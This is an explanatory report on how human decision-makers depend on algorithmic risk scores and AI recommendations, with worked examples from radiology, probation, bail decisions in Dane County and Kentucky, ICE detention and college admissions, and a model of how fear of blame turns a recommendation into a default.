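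Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from the X-ray experiment and got somewhat better results. Martin used 15 findings, where the main analysis by Agarwal and colleagues had used two broad ones, and counted correct yes-or-no judgments instead of measuring errors in probabilities. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more than others whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, and among equally accurate radiologists, those with better-matched confidence gained more. The last result makes sense if weighing advice depends partly on knowing when your own judgment is unreliable.

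Experience may also change how much weight radiologists give an AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned when to trust it, or begun to check it less carefully.

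Some of the radiologists' disagreements with the AI look mistaken. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. This isn't conclusive, because some clots could have cleared by then and the patients who had a second scan may not have been typical.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals would do best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They calculate that far more cases should go to radiologists with AI if radiologists could correctly combine the prediction with their own reading of the case.

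### Whether a track record can replace reasons

Doctors rely on many tests they can't explain in detail, because they know how often the results are right. A risk score with a good record might deserve the same trust.

Cutts accepts this for some predictions, despite the sweeping conclusion quoted earlier. If a tool predicts something other than what a person will do, such as whether a treatment will work, Cutts thinks an agency can justify using it without reasons for its predictions. The agency should compare the tool's errors, and who bears them, with those of unaided staff. Staff should use the tool only if it does at least as well, and they should then use its predictions consistently, without adjusting them. For example, a US court admitted results from TrueAllele, a program with secret code that analyses mixed DNA samples, on the ground that scientists can test a program's reliability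 without seeing the code.

A good track record can therefore justify following a score. But staff who consistently follow the score are not weighing it against other evidence. The agency would have to defend its policy by pointing to the tool's accuracy, and could not also claim that its staff correct the tool's mistakes.

A score's overall record is less useful when staff are supposed to weigh the score against other evidence. In the probation example, the record shows that "high" multiplies the odds by 4. It doesn't show how far to adjust those odds on learning that the man has lost his home. The score may already reflect that, since it could include almost anything in the file. Doctors face this problem less often with an ordinary blood test, because they know that the result doesn't already include the patient's cough.

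A more detailed record could solve the problem without any explanation of the model. The office could look up people with a "high" label who had also just lost their homes. If about 57% of them reoffended, losing a home adds information beyond the score, and if about 31% did, it doesn't. A few dozen cases would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart. Peng and colleagues say reliable collaboration requires this kind of joint information. But the office will have too few cases if a fact is rare and none if caseworkers notice it but never record it, and it may have wanted a human reviewer for just these kinds of facts.

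A reviewer can also change one input and see whether the score changes, as some Allegheny County screeners did. Cutts recommends this because it works even when the model is secret. If the reviewer removes the man's loss of housing and his score stays the same, the model probably did not use that fact directly, though it may still have used something closely related, such as missed appointments.

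Cutts argues that predictions about what a person will do, including reoffending, require reasons even when the tool is accurate, because people should have a fair chance to avoid a burden by choosing differently. The Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire that doctors use to predict opioid misuse, counts childhood sexual abuse as a risk factor if the patient is female. Its creator wanted to identify patients who needed closer observation, but some doctors have used it to refuse or withdraw pain medication. A woman who loses treatment because of this risk factor could have done nothing to avoid it. Cutts argues that a prediction based on facts that should not count deserves no weight, so asking the doctor to give it less weight does not solve the problem.

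Someone who rejects this moral principle could still accept an accurate, unexplained score for reoffending. The difficulty of weighing a score supports only the narrower conclusion that an agency should not expect staff to correct the score unless they can find out what it adds to the evidence they already have.

### Whether human judgment is any clearer

Human opinions can be just as opaque. If a psychiatrist writes that the man on probation is "dangerous", the caseworker may not know the reasons for that judgment, and the psychiatrist may not fully know them either. Cutts notes that people are very bad at recognising when irrelevant facts have influenced them or relevant ones have influenced them too much.

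A 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, which Cutts describes, shows how a reviewer can end up counting the same evidence twice. University counsellors predicted the grades of 162 first-year students using interviews, personality tests and other information. A simple equation that used only high school rank and an aptitude test score was slightly more accurate. Those two measures explained 31% of the variation in the students' grades but 49% of the variation in the counsellors' predictions, so the counsellors relied on them too heavily despite having much more information. Anyone who then added a student's high school rank to a counsellor's opinion would have counted the rank twice. A caseworker might do the same by adding a fact to a score that already reflects it.

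The psychiatrist's report does have one advantage over the score, because the caseworker can ask the psychiatrist whether it took the man's loss of housing into account. People may misjudge how much a fact influenced them, but they can usually say whether they knew it, and they can reconsider if they didn't. An agency could provide some of the same information about a score by listing the model's inputs beside it, although the radiologists ignored the overlap even when they knew what the AI had used.

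## How to tell agreement with a score from dependence on it

A reviewer can agree with a model nearly all the time without being influenced by it, so routine agreement alone proves little. But agencies can easily count how often staff decisions match a model's output, and auditors tend to suspect that staff are deferring to the model when the match is close. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wanted organisations to flag reviewers who both routinely agreed with an AI system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

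### High agreement, no influence

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims and a tool flags 5% of them as suspect. A reviewer who never sees the tool's output also flags 5%, and is no more likely to flag a claim the tool flagged than any other.

The tool flags 500 claims, and the reviewer flags 5% of those, which is 25. The tool passes the other 9,500, and the reviewer passes 95% of those, which is 9,025. The two therefore agree on 9,050 claims out of 10,000:

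0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, or 90.5%

Nearly all of this agreement comes from ordinary claims that neither the tool nor the reviewer flagged. The reviewer disagreed with the tool on 475 of the 500 claims it did flag, but an auditor who saw only the agreement figure might accuse the reviewer of rubber-stamping. In real cases, agreement could be even higher even if the tool had no influence on the reviewer, because a competent tool and a competent reviewer will often flag the same problems.

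A reviewer can also agree with a model less often but depend on it more. Suppose a model labels half of 1,000 people on probation "high risk" and half "low risk". In 400 cases the caseworker does whatever the label suggests. In the other 600 the label makes no difference, and the caseworker's decision happens to match it half the time. The decision therefore matches the label in 400 + 300 = 700 cases, or 70%. The caseworker departs from the label in 30% of cases, more than three times the rate in the benefits office, and so looks far more independent. Yet 40% of the people on probation would have received a different decision if their label had been different, compared with nobody in the benefits office.

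### Hiding the recommendation from a judge

Researchers can separate influence from coincidence by hiding the output in some cases and recording what it would have been. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a person's first hearing after arrest, the judge there decides whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which needs no deposit. A risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores the person, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of one or the other. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the assessment.

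The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge could see it, and in 69.9% when the judge could not. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway. The difference was 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 9.6 points. That range excludes zero, so the recommendation probably had some influence.

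The judge's overall rate of requiring cash bail would not have revealed that influence, because it was 25.2% without the assessment and 25.6% with it. Seeing the tool's recommendation raised the judge's use of cash bail from about 43% to 52% when the tool recommended cash bail, and lowered it from about 15% to 11% when the tool recommended a signature bond. The two changes nearly cancelled out because signature bond recommendations were more common.

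### A definition that needs no correct answer

Dependence is the extent to which the decision on the same case would change if the reviewer saw a different output. Lee and colleagues, who ran the admissions experiment mentioned earlier, call their version of it algorithmic sensitivity (AS) and define it as

AS = E[Y(high) − Y(low)]

Y(high) is the decision the reviewer would make on a case after seeing the more favourable of two outputs, and Y(low) is the decision after seeing the less favourable one. Each is 1 if the decision favours the person and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over all cases. For the man on probation, the "high" output is the lower risk score, because it is more favourable to him. If 40% of people would get a favourable decision with the better output and 30% with the worse one, AS is 10 percentage points. A negative AS means that reviewers tend to react against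 the output.

This definition compares two possible decisions on one file, so nobody has to know which decision is right. That is useful in admissions, where a university pursues several aims and has no definitive list of the applicants who deserved a place. But AS doesn't separate good dependence from bad. A reviewer ought to respond when an accurate model gives a different output for a good reason. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. If reviewers follow the output in 10% of cases and react against it in another 10%, AS could be zero even though the output affected a fifth of all decisions.

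*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Eight reported how often people's decisions agreed with the AI, which includes cases where they would have given the same answer without it. Eight reported how often people switched from their first answer after seeing the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own earlier judgment.

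Counting only these disagreements excludes coincidental agreement, but it requires people to record a judgment before they see the output. It also leaves out cases where the person's judgment matched the output from the start, even though a different output might have changed the person's mind. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead uses some data that compares people who received advice with a control group that didn't. It counts any movement away from the advice as zero acceptance, whereas AS would count it as negative. Most of this research also involves people with no professional stake in the task. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants.

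### The college admissions experiment

Lee and colleagues measured how much admissions officers at a highly selective US university depended on a score when making real decisions in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had made standardised tests optional during the pandemic, and applications had risen, so officers had less information about each applicant and less time to read each file. The university introduced the score, which ran from 1 to 10, to help them prioritise files.

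Deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical, so the researchers trained two models that the university could reasonably have used. Both used the same method and the same information from the application form, including grades, essays and activities. The researchers trained one on the 2020–21 admissions decisions and the other on those decisions plus the previous year's. On applications outside their training data, the models performed about equally well, ranking a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 86.9% and 87.8% of the time.

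The two models often gave the same applicant different scores, as equally accurate models can. Their scores differed for 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73.2%), by about two steps on average. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the officers, who did not know which model had produced it.

Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. The models were trained on the university's past decisions, so officers would probably have admitted many of the high scorers anyway. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that officers deferred to the score.

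The random choice makes it possible to remove this overlap. Among applicants whom the models disagreed about, chance alone determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower score:

| | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score (7,166 applicants) | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 points |
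| Second model gave the higher score (7,139 applicants) | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 points |

The differences come from unrounded rates. They give an estimated AS of 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the data are consistent with no dependence.

### How much dependence the result rules out

Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of the applicants in this comparison got in, so an effect of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chance to about 5.1%, an increase of more than a quarter. The central estimate of 0.42 points would be an increase of about a tenth. The experiment rules out officers simply following the score, but it doesn't rule out an influence large enough to matter to an applicant.

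If officers did depend on the score, a large difference between scores should have affected them more than a small one. The researchers report no consistent pattern of this kind. Their breakdown contains a slip, however: for applicants whom the first model rated higher, it subtracts the admission rates in the wrong order. Correcting the order and combining both groups gives these effects of seeing the higher score:

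| Steps between the two scores | Applicants | Change in the chance of admission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 points |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.3 points |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 points |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 points |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 points |

The effect grows over the first three rows, as we would expect with dependence on the score, and then disappears and reverses. The later rows contain far fewer people, so their results could be noise, but the earlier rise could be noise too. The slip does not affect the overall estimate of 0.42 points, but it makes the evidence against dependence a little weaker than the paper's discussion suggests.

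Low admission rates could also have hidden an effect, because officers would have rejected most of these applicants whatever the score. The researchers therefore looked separately at 3,561 applicants whom the two models scored differently, with at least one giving a 9 or 10. These applicants were more likely to be admitted. With the same correction, the higher score raised their chance of admission by about half a percentage point, again too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

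Officers had plenty of room to disagree with the score. The university never used it as a threshold for admitting or eliminating applicants, and presented it as a rough guide to where officers should direct their attention. Officers also read whole files, including recommendation letters that neither model had used. Any of these features might explain the small effect, but the experiment did not vary them. Dependence could be much stronger where a score triggers a preset decision or staff have no time to read the file. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of felony sentencing in Virginia found that higher risk scores led to longer sentences, although judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores.

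It is also unclear how the officers used the score. They may have given it little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. In the second case, a 1 in place of the 8 could still have changed their decisions.

Because every officer saw a score for every applicant, the experiment measures the effect of seeing one score rather than another, not the effect of seeing a score. If seeing any score led officers to spend less time on essays, that could change who got in while AS stayed at zero. Detecting this effect would require leaving the score out of some files, as the Dane County trial did.

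### What an agency would have to record

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance for auditing AI systems, asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. Such a log can help an agency find faulty outputs. It can't measure dependence, because it contains no information about what the reviewer would have decided with a different output or with none. For that, the agency would need to record the following for every case:

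- the output, including when the reviewer does not see it
- whether the reviewer saw it, and which version of the model produced it
- the decision, and who made it
- how often that reviewer had already worked with the model's outputs

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes an output as "silently deployed" when the model runs as usual and the system stores the result without showing it to the reviewer.

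The agency would then have to hide the output in a random sample of cases. If it let staff choose when to look, they might look mainly at difficult files, and the comparison would be misleading. An agency that is replacing its model could instead run the old and new models side by side for a few months and randomly choose which output staff see, much as the university did. This would be fair only if both models were good enough to use.

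Either comparison needs many cases. Suppose about a quarter of an office's decisions go against the person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 percentage points, the office would need roughly 1,200 cases that reviewers decide with the output and 1,200 that they decide without it. A small office might have to collect data for years or pool its results with other offices.

Randomly choosing which cases show the score can still give the wrong answer if reviewers change with experience. After a year with the score, a caseworker may have stopped reading old arrest records closely. When the agency hides the score, this caseworker will decide differently from a colleague who has never used it. Comparing cases with and without the score then doesn't show how decisions have changed since the model arrived. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and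 found that only 51 dealt with changes of this kind. The Dane County trial randomised by case. In an earlier analysis of it, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found no sign that seeing the assessment in one case affected later ones, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect this.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising reviewers instead. Some would always see the output, some never would, and the rest would start or stop seeing it on different dates. The agency could then split the total effect of the output into an immediate effect, from seeing it for the first time, and a habituation effect, from long use. If caseworkers ignored the score in their first month but followed it by the end of the year, the immediate effect would be close to zero and the habituation effect large, and a short pilot would have measured only the immediate effect. Reviewers who stopped seeing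 the output would show whether long use had changed how they decide without it.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) suggests simpler checks. It treats the rate at which staff reject outputs as a starting point for investigation. It also suggests regularly giving staff a case to decide without the algorithm, and planting wrong outputs to see whether they notice. The regulator published its final guidelines in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

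Planted errors test dependence directly, since the agency knows what the output should have been. They work best in practice files, where a missed error can't harm a real claimant. The errors need to resemble the model's real mistakes, because staff who catch an absurd score may still follow a plausible wrong one. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm openly. The checks could therefore discourage independent judgment, depending on how the agency runs them and explains them to staff.

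## When a recommendation becomes the default decision

A recommendation can change a reviewer's decision by providing information about the case, or by changing the consequences the reviewer would face for a mistake. A judge who releases a defendant against a tool's advice may expect more blame for any new crime than if the tool had given none. Experiments that vary the output, like the one in college admissions, measure both effects together. The difference still matters because a judge who only fears more blame has learned nothing about the defendant that would justify a different decision.

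Fear of blame can turn a recommendation into a default even when no software pre-fills the decision. If a decision turns out badly, a judge has to justify it only if it went against the recommendation.

### How a penalty moves the judge's limit

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) uses a mathematical model to separate the two effects. In the model, a judge must release or detain a defendant before trial. A released defendant either complies, by returning to court and committing no new offence, or does not.

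The judge can make two kinds of mistake. Detaining someone who would have complied carries a loss of *c*_I, and releasing someone who then fails to comply carries a loss of *c*_II. Suppose these losses are 1 and 3. If the judge estimates the risk of noncompliance at *p*, releasing the defendant has an expected loss of 3*p* and detaining them has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 25%, so the judge releases defendants up to that risk and detains the rest.

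McLaughlin and Spiess then add a penalty for mistakes that go against a recommendation. Suppose the penalty is 2 for a wrongful release when the tool recommended detention. The expected loss from releasing is then 5*p*, which equals the expected loss from detaining, 1 − *p*, when *p* is about 17%. Suppose also that the penalty is 1 for a wrongful detention when the tool recommended release. The expected loss from detaining is then 2 × (1 − *p*), which equals the expected loss from releasing, 3*p*, when *p* is 40%.

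| | No recommendation | Release recommended | Detention recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of detaining someone who would have complied | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of releasing someone who does not comply | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Highest risk at which the judge releases | 25% | 40% | 17% |

With Δ_I as the penalty for wrongly detaining against advice and Δ_II as the penalty for wrongly releasing against it, the limits are:

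- no recommendation: *c*_I / (*c*_I + *c*_II)
- release recommended: (*c*_I + Δ_I) / (*c*_I + *c*_II + Δ_I)
- detention recommended: *c*_I / (*c*_I + *c*_II + Δ_II)

The judge compares these limits with a risk estimate that already includes the information in the recommendation. For example, a judge who has read the file might put a defendant's risk at 15%. The tool then recommends detention, and because it is fairly reliable, the judge raises the estimate to 20%. That is still below 25%, so the information alone would not change the decision. But it is above 17%, so a judge who fears the penalty detains the defendant.

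If the judge's final estimate is between 17% and 40%, the judge follows the tool's recommendation. More evidence about the defendant can change the decision only if it moves the estimate out of that range.

The penalty in this model applies only when the judge is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed penalty for every departure, such as the time it takes to justify one. A fixed penalty of 0.5 would put the limits at 12.5% and 37.5%. If the fixed penalty for departing from detention advice were more than 1, the judge would detain even a defendant who was certain to comply.

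A score without a recommendation can have a similar effect if the judge reads a high score as advice to detain. Suppose the penalty for a wrongful release is twice the predicted risk. A score of 90% then adds a penalty of 1.8 and lowers the judge's limit to about 17%, while a score of 30% adds 0.6 and lowers it to about 22%.

### How private information gets lost

Suppose the tool recommends detention for 100 defendants. After questioning them and taking the advice into account, the judge thinks 50 have a 20% risk and the other 50 have a 30% risk.

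Without a penalty, the judge releases the first 50 and detains the rest. About 10 of those released will not comply, a loss of 3 each, and about 35 of those detained would have complied, a loss of 1 each. The total loss is 65. With the penalty, the judge detains all 100, and 75 of them would have complied, so the total is 75. The judge has the same private information but no longer acts on it. Someone reading the court's records would see 100 detentions and could not tell that the judge had doubts about half of them.

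If the tool had recommended release for all 100 and the judge had made the same estimates, the penalty for wrongful detention would have led the judge to release everyone. About 25 would not have complied, and the total loss would again have been 75.

Now suppose the judge's estimates would have been the same without the recommendations. The judge would then do better with no tool (65) than with either recommendation (75). McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can happen when there is a penalty. Without a penalty, a recommendation that the judge interprets correctly never makes decisions worse on average. They propose withholding some recommendations to reduce the damage.

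The penalty matters most in difficult cases. If questioning had shown that half the defendants had a 5% risk and the other half a 60% risk, the judge would have made the same decisions with or without the penalty. As the penalty grows, the judge departs from the recommendation only when almost certain that it is wrong.

### Whether people blame reviewers more for departing from advice

The penalty in the model can come from different sources. McLaughlin and Spiess note that doctors sued for malpractice may have to show that they followed accepted practice, and that formal evaluations of judges consider the reasoning in their written opinions. They expect the penalty to be heavier for some mistakes than for others. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test might annoy an insurer but is unlikely to be sued, and nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

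The penalty could also be psychological. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and a judge may compare the actual outcome with the likely outcome of following the advice. If losses count twice as much as gains, the penalty for each mistake equals the original loss from it. In the bail example, the limits would then be 14% and 40%, even if nobody else would blame the judge.

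Direct evidence of a penalty comes from medicine. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants considered the radiologist more culpable if AI had found the abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). For the brain bleed, 72.9% found the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too, according to a vendor's summary, AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*. If the chance of liability were all that mattered, the penalty for missing a bleed would be 46% higher when the AI had flagged it than when the AI had also missed it. The same increase would lower the judge's limit in the bail example from 25% to about 19%.

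The size of the penalty seems to depend on what people know about the tool and how the radiologist worked. When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were wrong, the share who found the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later experiment in which 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice.

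By contrast, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) found no evidence that an algorithm changes how much the public blames a judge, whether the judge agrees or disagrees with it. Their paper, *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, reports two survey experiments on three representative US samples.

Judges could still fear blame that the average survey participant would not assign, because a single case can attract a great deal of attention and an election opponent can use it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. Such cases help explain why a judge might be afraid, but not how often that fear changes a decision.

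### Kentucky's experiment with lenient recommendations

Albright's main evidence comes from a change in Kentucky that gave judges a recommendation but no new prediction. Judges there usually set bail in a few minutes over the phone, after a court employee known as a pretrial officer describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer also works out a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions. In the version Albright studied, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and not having lived at a verified local address for a year added 2. Judges heard only whether the score was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

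Until June 2011, the category came without a recommendation. A state law then set a recommendation of "lenient bail", meaning release without posting money, for defendants in the low and moderate categories. It set no recommendation for the high category. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

The legislature wanted to reduce the jail population, and it recommended lenient bail far more often than judges had been setting it. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had set lenient bail in only 32% of all cases. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to recommend lenient bail for scores below 4 instead of below 14.

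The law should have had no effect if recommendations only inform judges, because judges could already hear the risk category that determined the recommendation. If recommendations also change the consequences of a mistake, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones.

Albright tested these predictions on more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same. The first test compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who had started to receive a recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who had not. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general shift towards leniency, would cancel out. Relative to the high-risk group, the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 16 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about half.

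Judges became more likely to set lenient bail at every score from 0 to 13. The rate rose by 14.8 percentage points from 60% at a score of 0, and by 10.1 points from 18% at a score of 13.

Defendants who scored 0 differ from high-risk defendants in many ways, so Albright also compared defendants on either side of the boundary between 13 and 14. After the law took effect, being just below the boundary raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation was only part of the reason, because defendants just below the boundary were also labeled "moderate" instead of "high," and fewer of them had felony convictions. The same differences existed before the law, when being just below the boundary raised the chance by 6.5 points. Subtracting this leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate for defendants who scored 14.

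### Other explanations for the rise

The law made other changes that could have affected these results. It required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which might have changed the mix of defendants who reached the judges. Albright therefore excluded those offences.

A harder problem is that the law also required judges to consider the risk category, which had been optional. Some judges might have become more lenient because they were hearing "moderate risk" for the first time, in which case the information would explain part of the rise.

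To estimate how often judges had used the risk categories before the law, Albright compared defendants just on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, who had different labels but always the same recommendation. Being just inside the low category raised the chance of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the label had the same effect whenever judges heard it, they must already have been using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

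At the boundary between 13 and 14, the effect of the recommendation in percentage points would then be

6.2 − 0.2 × *L*

where *L* is the effect of being labelled moderate instead of high, and 0.2 is the share of cases in which judges had not used the label before. Albright calculates that *L* lies between 0 and 8.1 points, so the recommendation raised lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 points. This is the source of the paper's main result, an increase of 30% to 40% for marginal cases.

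The lower figure depends heavily on the 80% estimate, which comes from less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had used the categories in only half of cases, the same calculation would not rule out that the recommendation had no effect at this boundary.

Albright's other test, which does not rely on that estimate, covers people arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of 0, meaning no pending cases, previous convictions or missed court dates. Judges hardly needed a label to know that these defendants were low risk, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The label might have reassured a few judges, but it is unlikely to explain most of this increase.

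The estimated effect varies between versions of the paper. Albright's March 2024 draft put it at 50% for marginal cases and also reported that white defendants benefited more than Black defendants with the same score. Another working-paper version put the effect for marginal cases at 40%. The April 2025 version gives a range of 30% to 40%, which accounts for judges who had not used the risk categories before.

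### Why the recommendation might have worked

Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a defendant committed a crime after release, the judge could blame the legislature. Some judges in New York City have similarly said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

This account differs slightly from McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a recommendation adds a penalty for going against it. In Albright's account, a lenient recommendation also reduces the penalty for being wrong while following it. The two can have the same effect on decisions. In the bail example, the limit for release rises from 25% to 40% if we either add 1 to the loss from a wrongful detention or halve the loss from a wrongful release, from 3 to 1.5. Protection from blame seems the more likely explanation in Kentucky, because people rarely find out that a detention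 was a mistake.

But the Kentucky data cannot show that blame was the reason. Judges might have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's view of how to balance liberty against risk. Some might have followed it to avoid giving a reason for an override, although a couple of words on the phone would have taken very little effort. In either case, the recommendation would affect decisions without giving the judge any new information about the defendant.

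Kentucky's judges still departed from the recommendation often. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient bail rose 16 points from 31%, but remained below half. The American Constitution Society (2018) estimated that full compliance would have raised the pretrial release rate for these defendants by 37 points. Judges also vary widely in how often they follow such advice. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The researchers could not explain about half of this variation from what they knew about the judges.

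### What happens when a release recommendation disappears

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change to Kentucky's. Until 2017, its risk tool could recommend detaining an immigrant, releasing them or referring the case to a supervisor. ICE then changed the tool so that it never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

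According to Hausman's article, officers had been overriding the tool's recommendations to release well over half the time, but almost never its recommendations to detain. The release recommendations may still have made release easier to defend when officers followed them. After the change, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released someone against the tool's recommendation, so departing from it had a more immediate consequence than possible public criticism.

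The ICE evidence is less clear than the Kentucky evidence about the effect of recommendations alone. Albright notes that the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so officers may also have been responding to different information about risk.

### When judges face voters

If fear of blame makes judges follow detention advice, they should follow it more closely when they have more to lose. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this around competitive partisan elections by comparing the bail decisions of judges who were up for re-election with those of judges who were not.

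The study's data, described in its online appendix, cover 38,953 cases and 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the judges faced re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, but judges released 67% of those defendants at some point before trial, so they could have followed the advice much more often.

Judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to detain high-risk defendants, as the algorithm recommended. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The more likely explanation is that a visible mistake temporarily had worse consequences for them, since they are unlikely to have trusted the algorithm more for such a short time.

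The recommendation's role is still somewhat uncertain, because judges would be most afraid to release high-risk defendants before an election even without an algorithm. To show that elections make the advice itself more influential, researchers would need to compare defendants who scored just above and just below the cutoff for recommending detention, and find that the gap in their release rates grows during a campaign.

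Despite the extra detentions, rates of pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) hardly changed. The researchers conclude that greater public scrutiny, at least from elections of this kind, does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

### Whether a protective default constrains judges or helps them

McLaughlin and Spiess assume at first that the judge and the agency agree about how bad each mistake is. Any penalty then pushes the judge away from the decision both would prefer. But McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that a penalty can improve decisions if the two disagree to begin with.

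Judges have a reason to be more cautious than the public would want. The Minneapolis Fed points out that a judge's mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision. The harm from an unnecessary detention is less obvious but can be serious. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail of $7,500 for a man facing drug, traffic and gun charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

Suppose the agency and the judge both give a wrongful detention a weight of 1. The agency gives a wrongful release a weight of 3, but the judge, worried about the next election, gives it a weight of 9. The agency would want the judge to release defendants with a risk of up to 25%, but the judge's limit is 10%. If a release recommendation made a wrongful release less damaging to the judge personally, lowering its weight from 9 to 3, the limit would return to 25%. The judge could then act on private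 information about the defendant with less worry about bad press.

The default helps this judge. It leaves the same options available but makes one of them less frightening. The judge's decisions now depend more on the recommendation, but they may also be closer to what the judge thinks is right for the defendant.

The same protection can go too far. If the recommendation reduced the judge's cost to 1.5, the limit would be 40%, and the judge would release people the agency would want to detain. A penalty for going against detention advice would make an already cautious judge even more cautious. If the penalty added 2 to the cost of 9, the limit would fall from 10% to about 8%.

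Judges can also use a tool to justify harsh decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* links judges' selective use of scores to heavy caseloads, public scrutiny, and their legal duty to impose the least restrictive conditions. A detention recommendation can make it easier for a judge to avoid explaining why a less restrictive condition would not have been enough.

Whether a release default improves decisions therefore depends on whether its designer understands the harms involved better than the judge does. Kentucky could have used the same risk scores to suggest that judges be stricter, by recommending lenient bail only for scores below 2. The legislature set out its choice in a public law, so voters and judges could see who had made it.

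Albright's study does not settle whether Kentucky got the balance right, because it measures bail decisions and not what defendants did afterwards. To find out, the state would need to know how often people who received lenient bail because of the recommendation missed court or committed new offences. It would also need to check whether judges still overrode the recommendation when they had important information that the score left out, such as a threat described in the police report.

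## Automation bias and anchoring in clinical decisions

A judge may follow a recommendation they know is wrong because they fear blame. A wrong output can also convince the reviewer, or stop them from looking for evidence against it. Medicine is a good place to study these effects because researchers can often check a diagnosis against a biopsy or years of follow-up.

### Anchoring, errors and complacency

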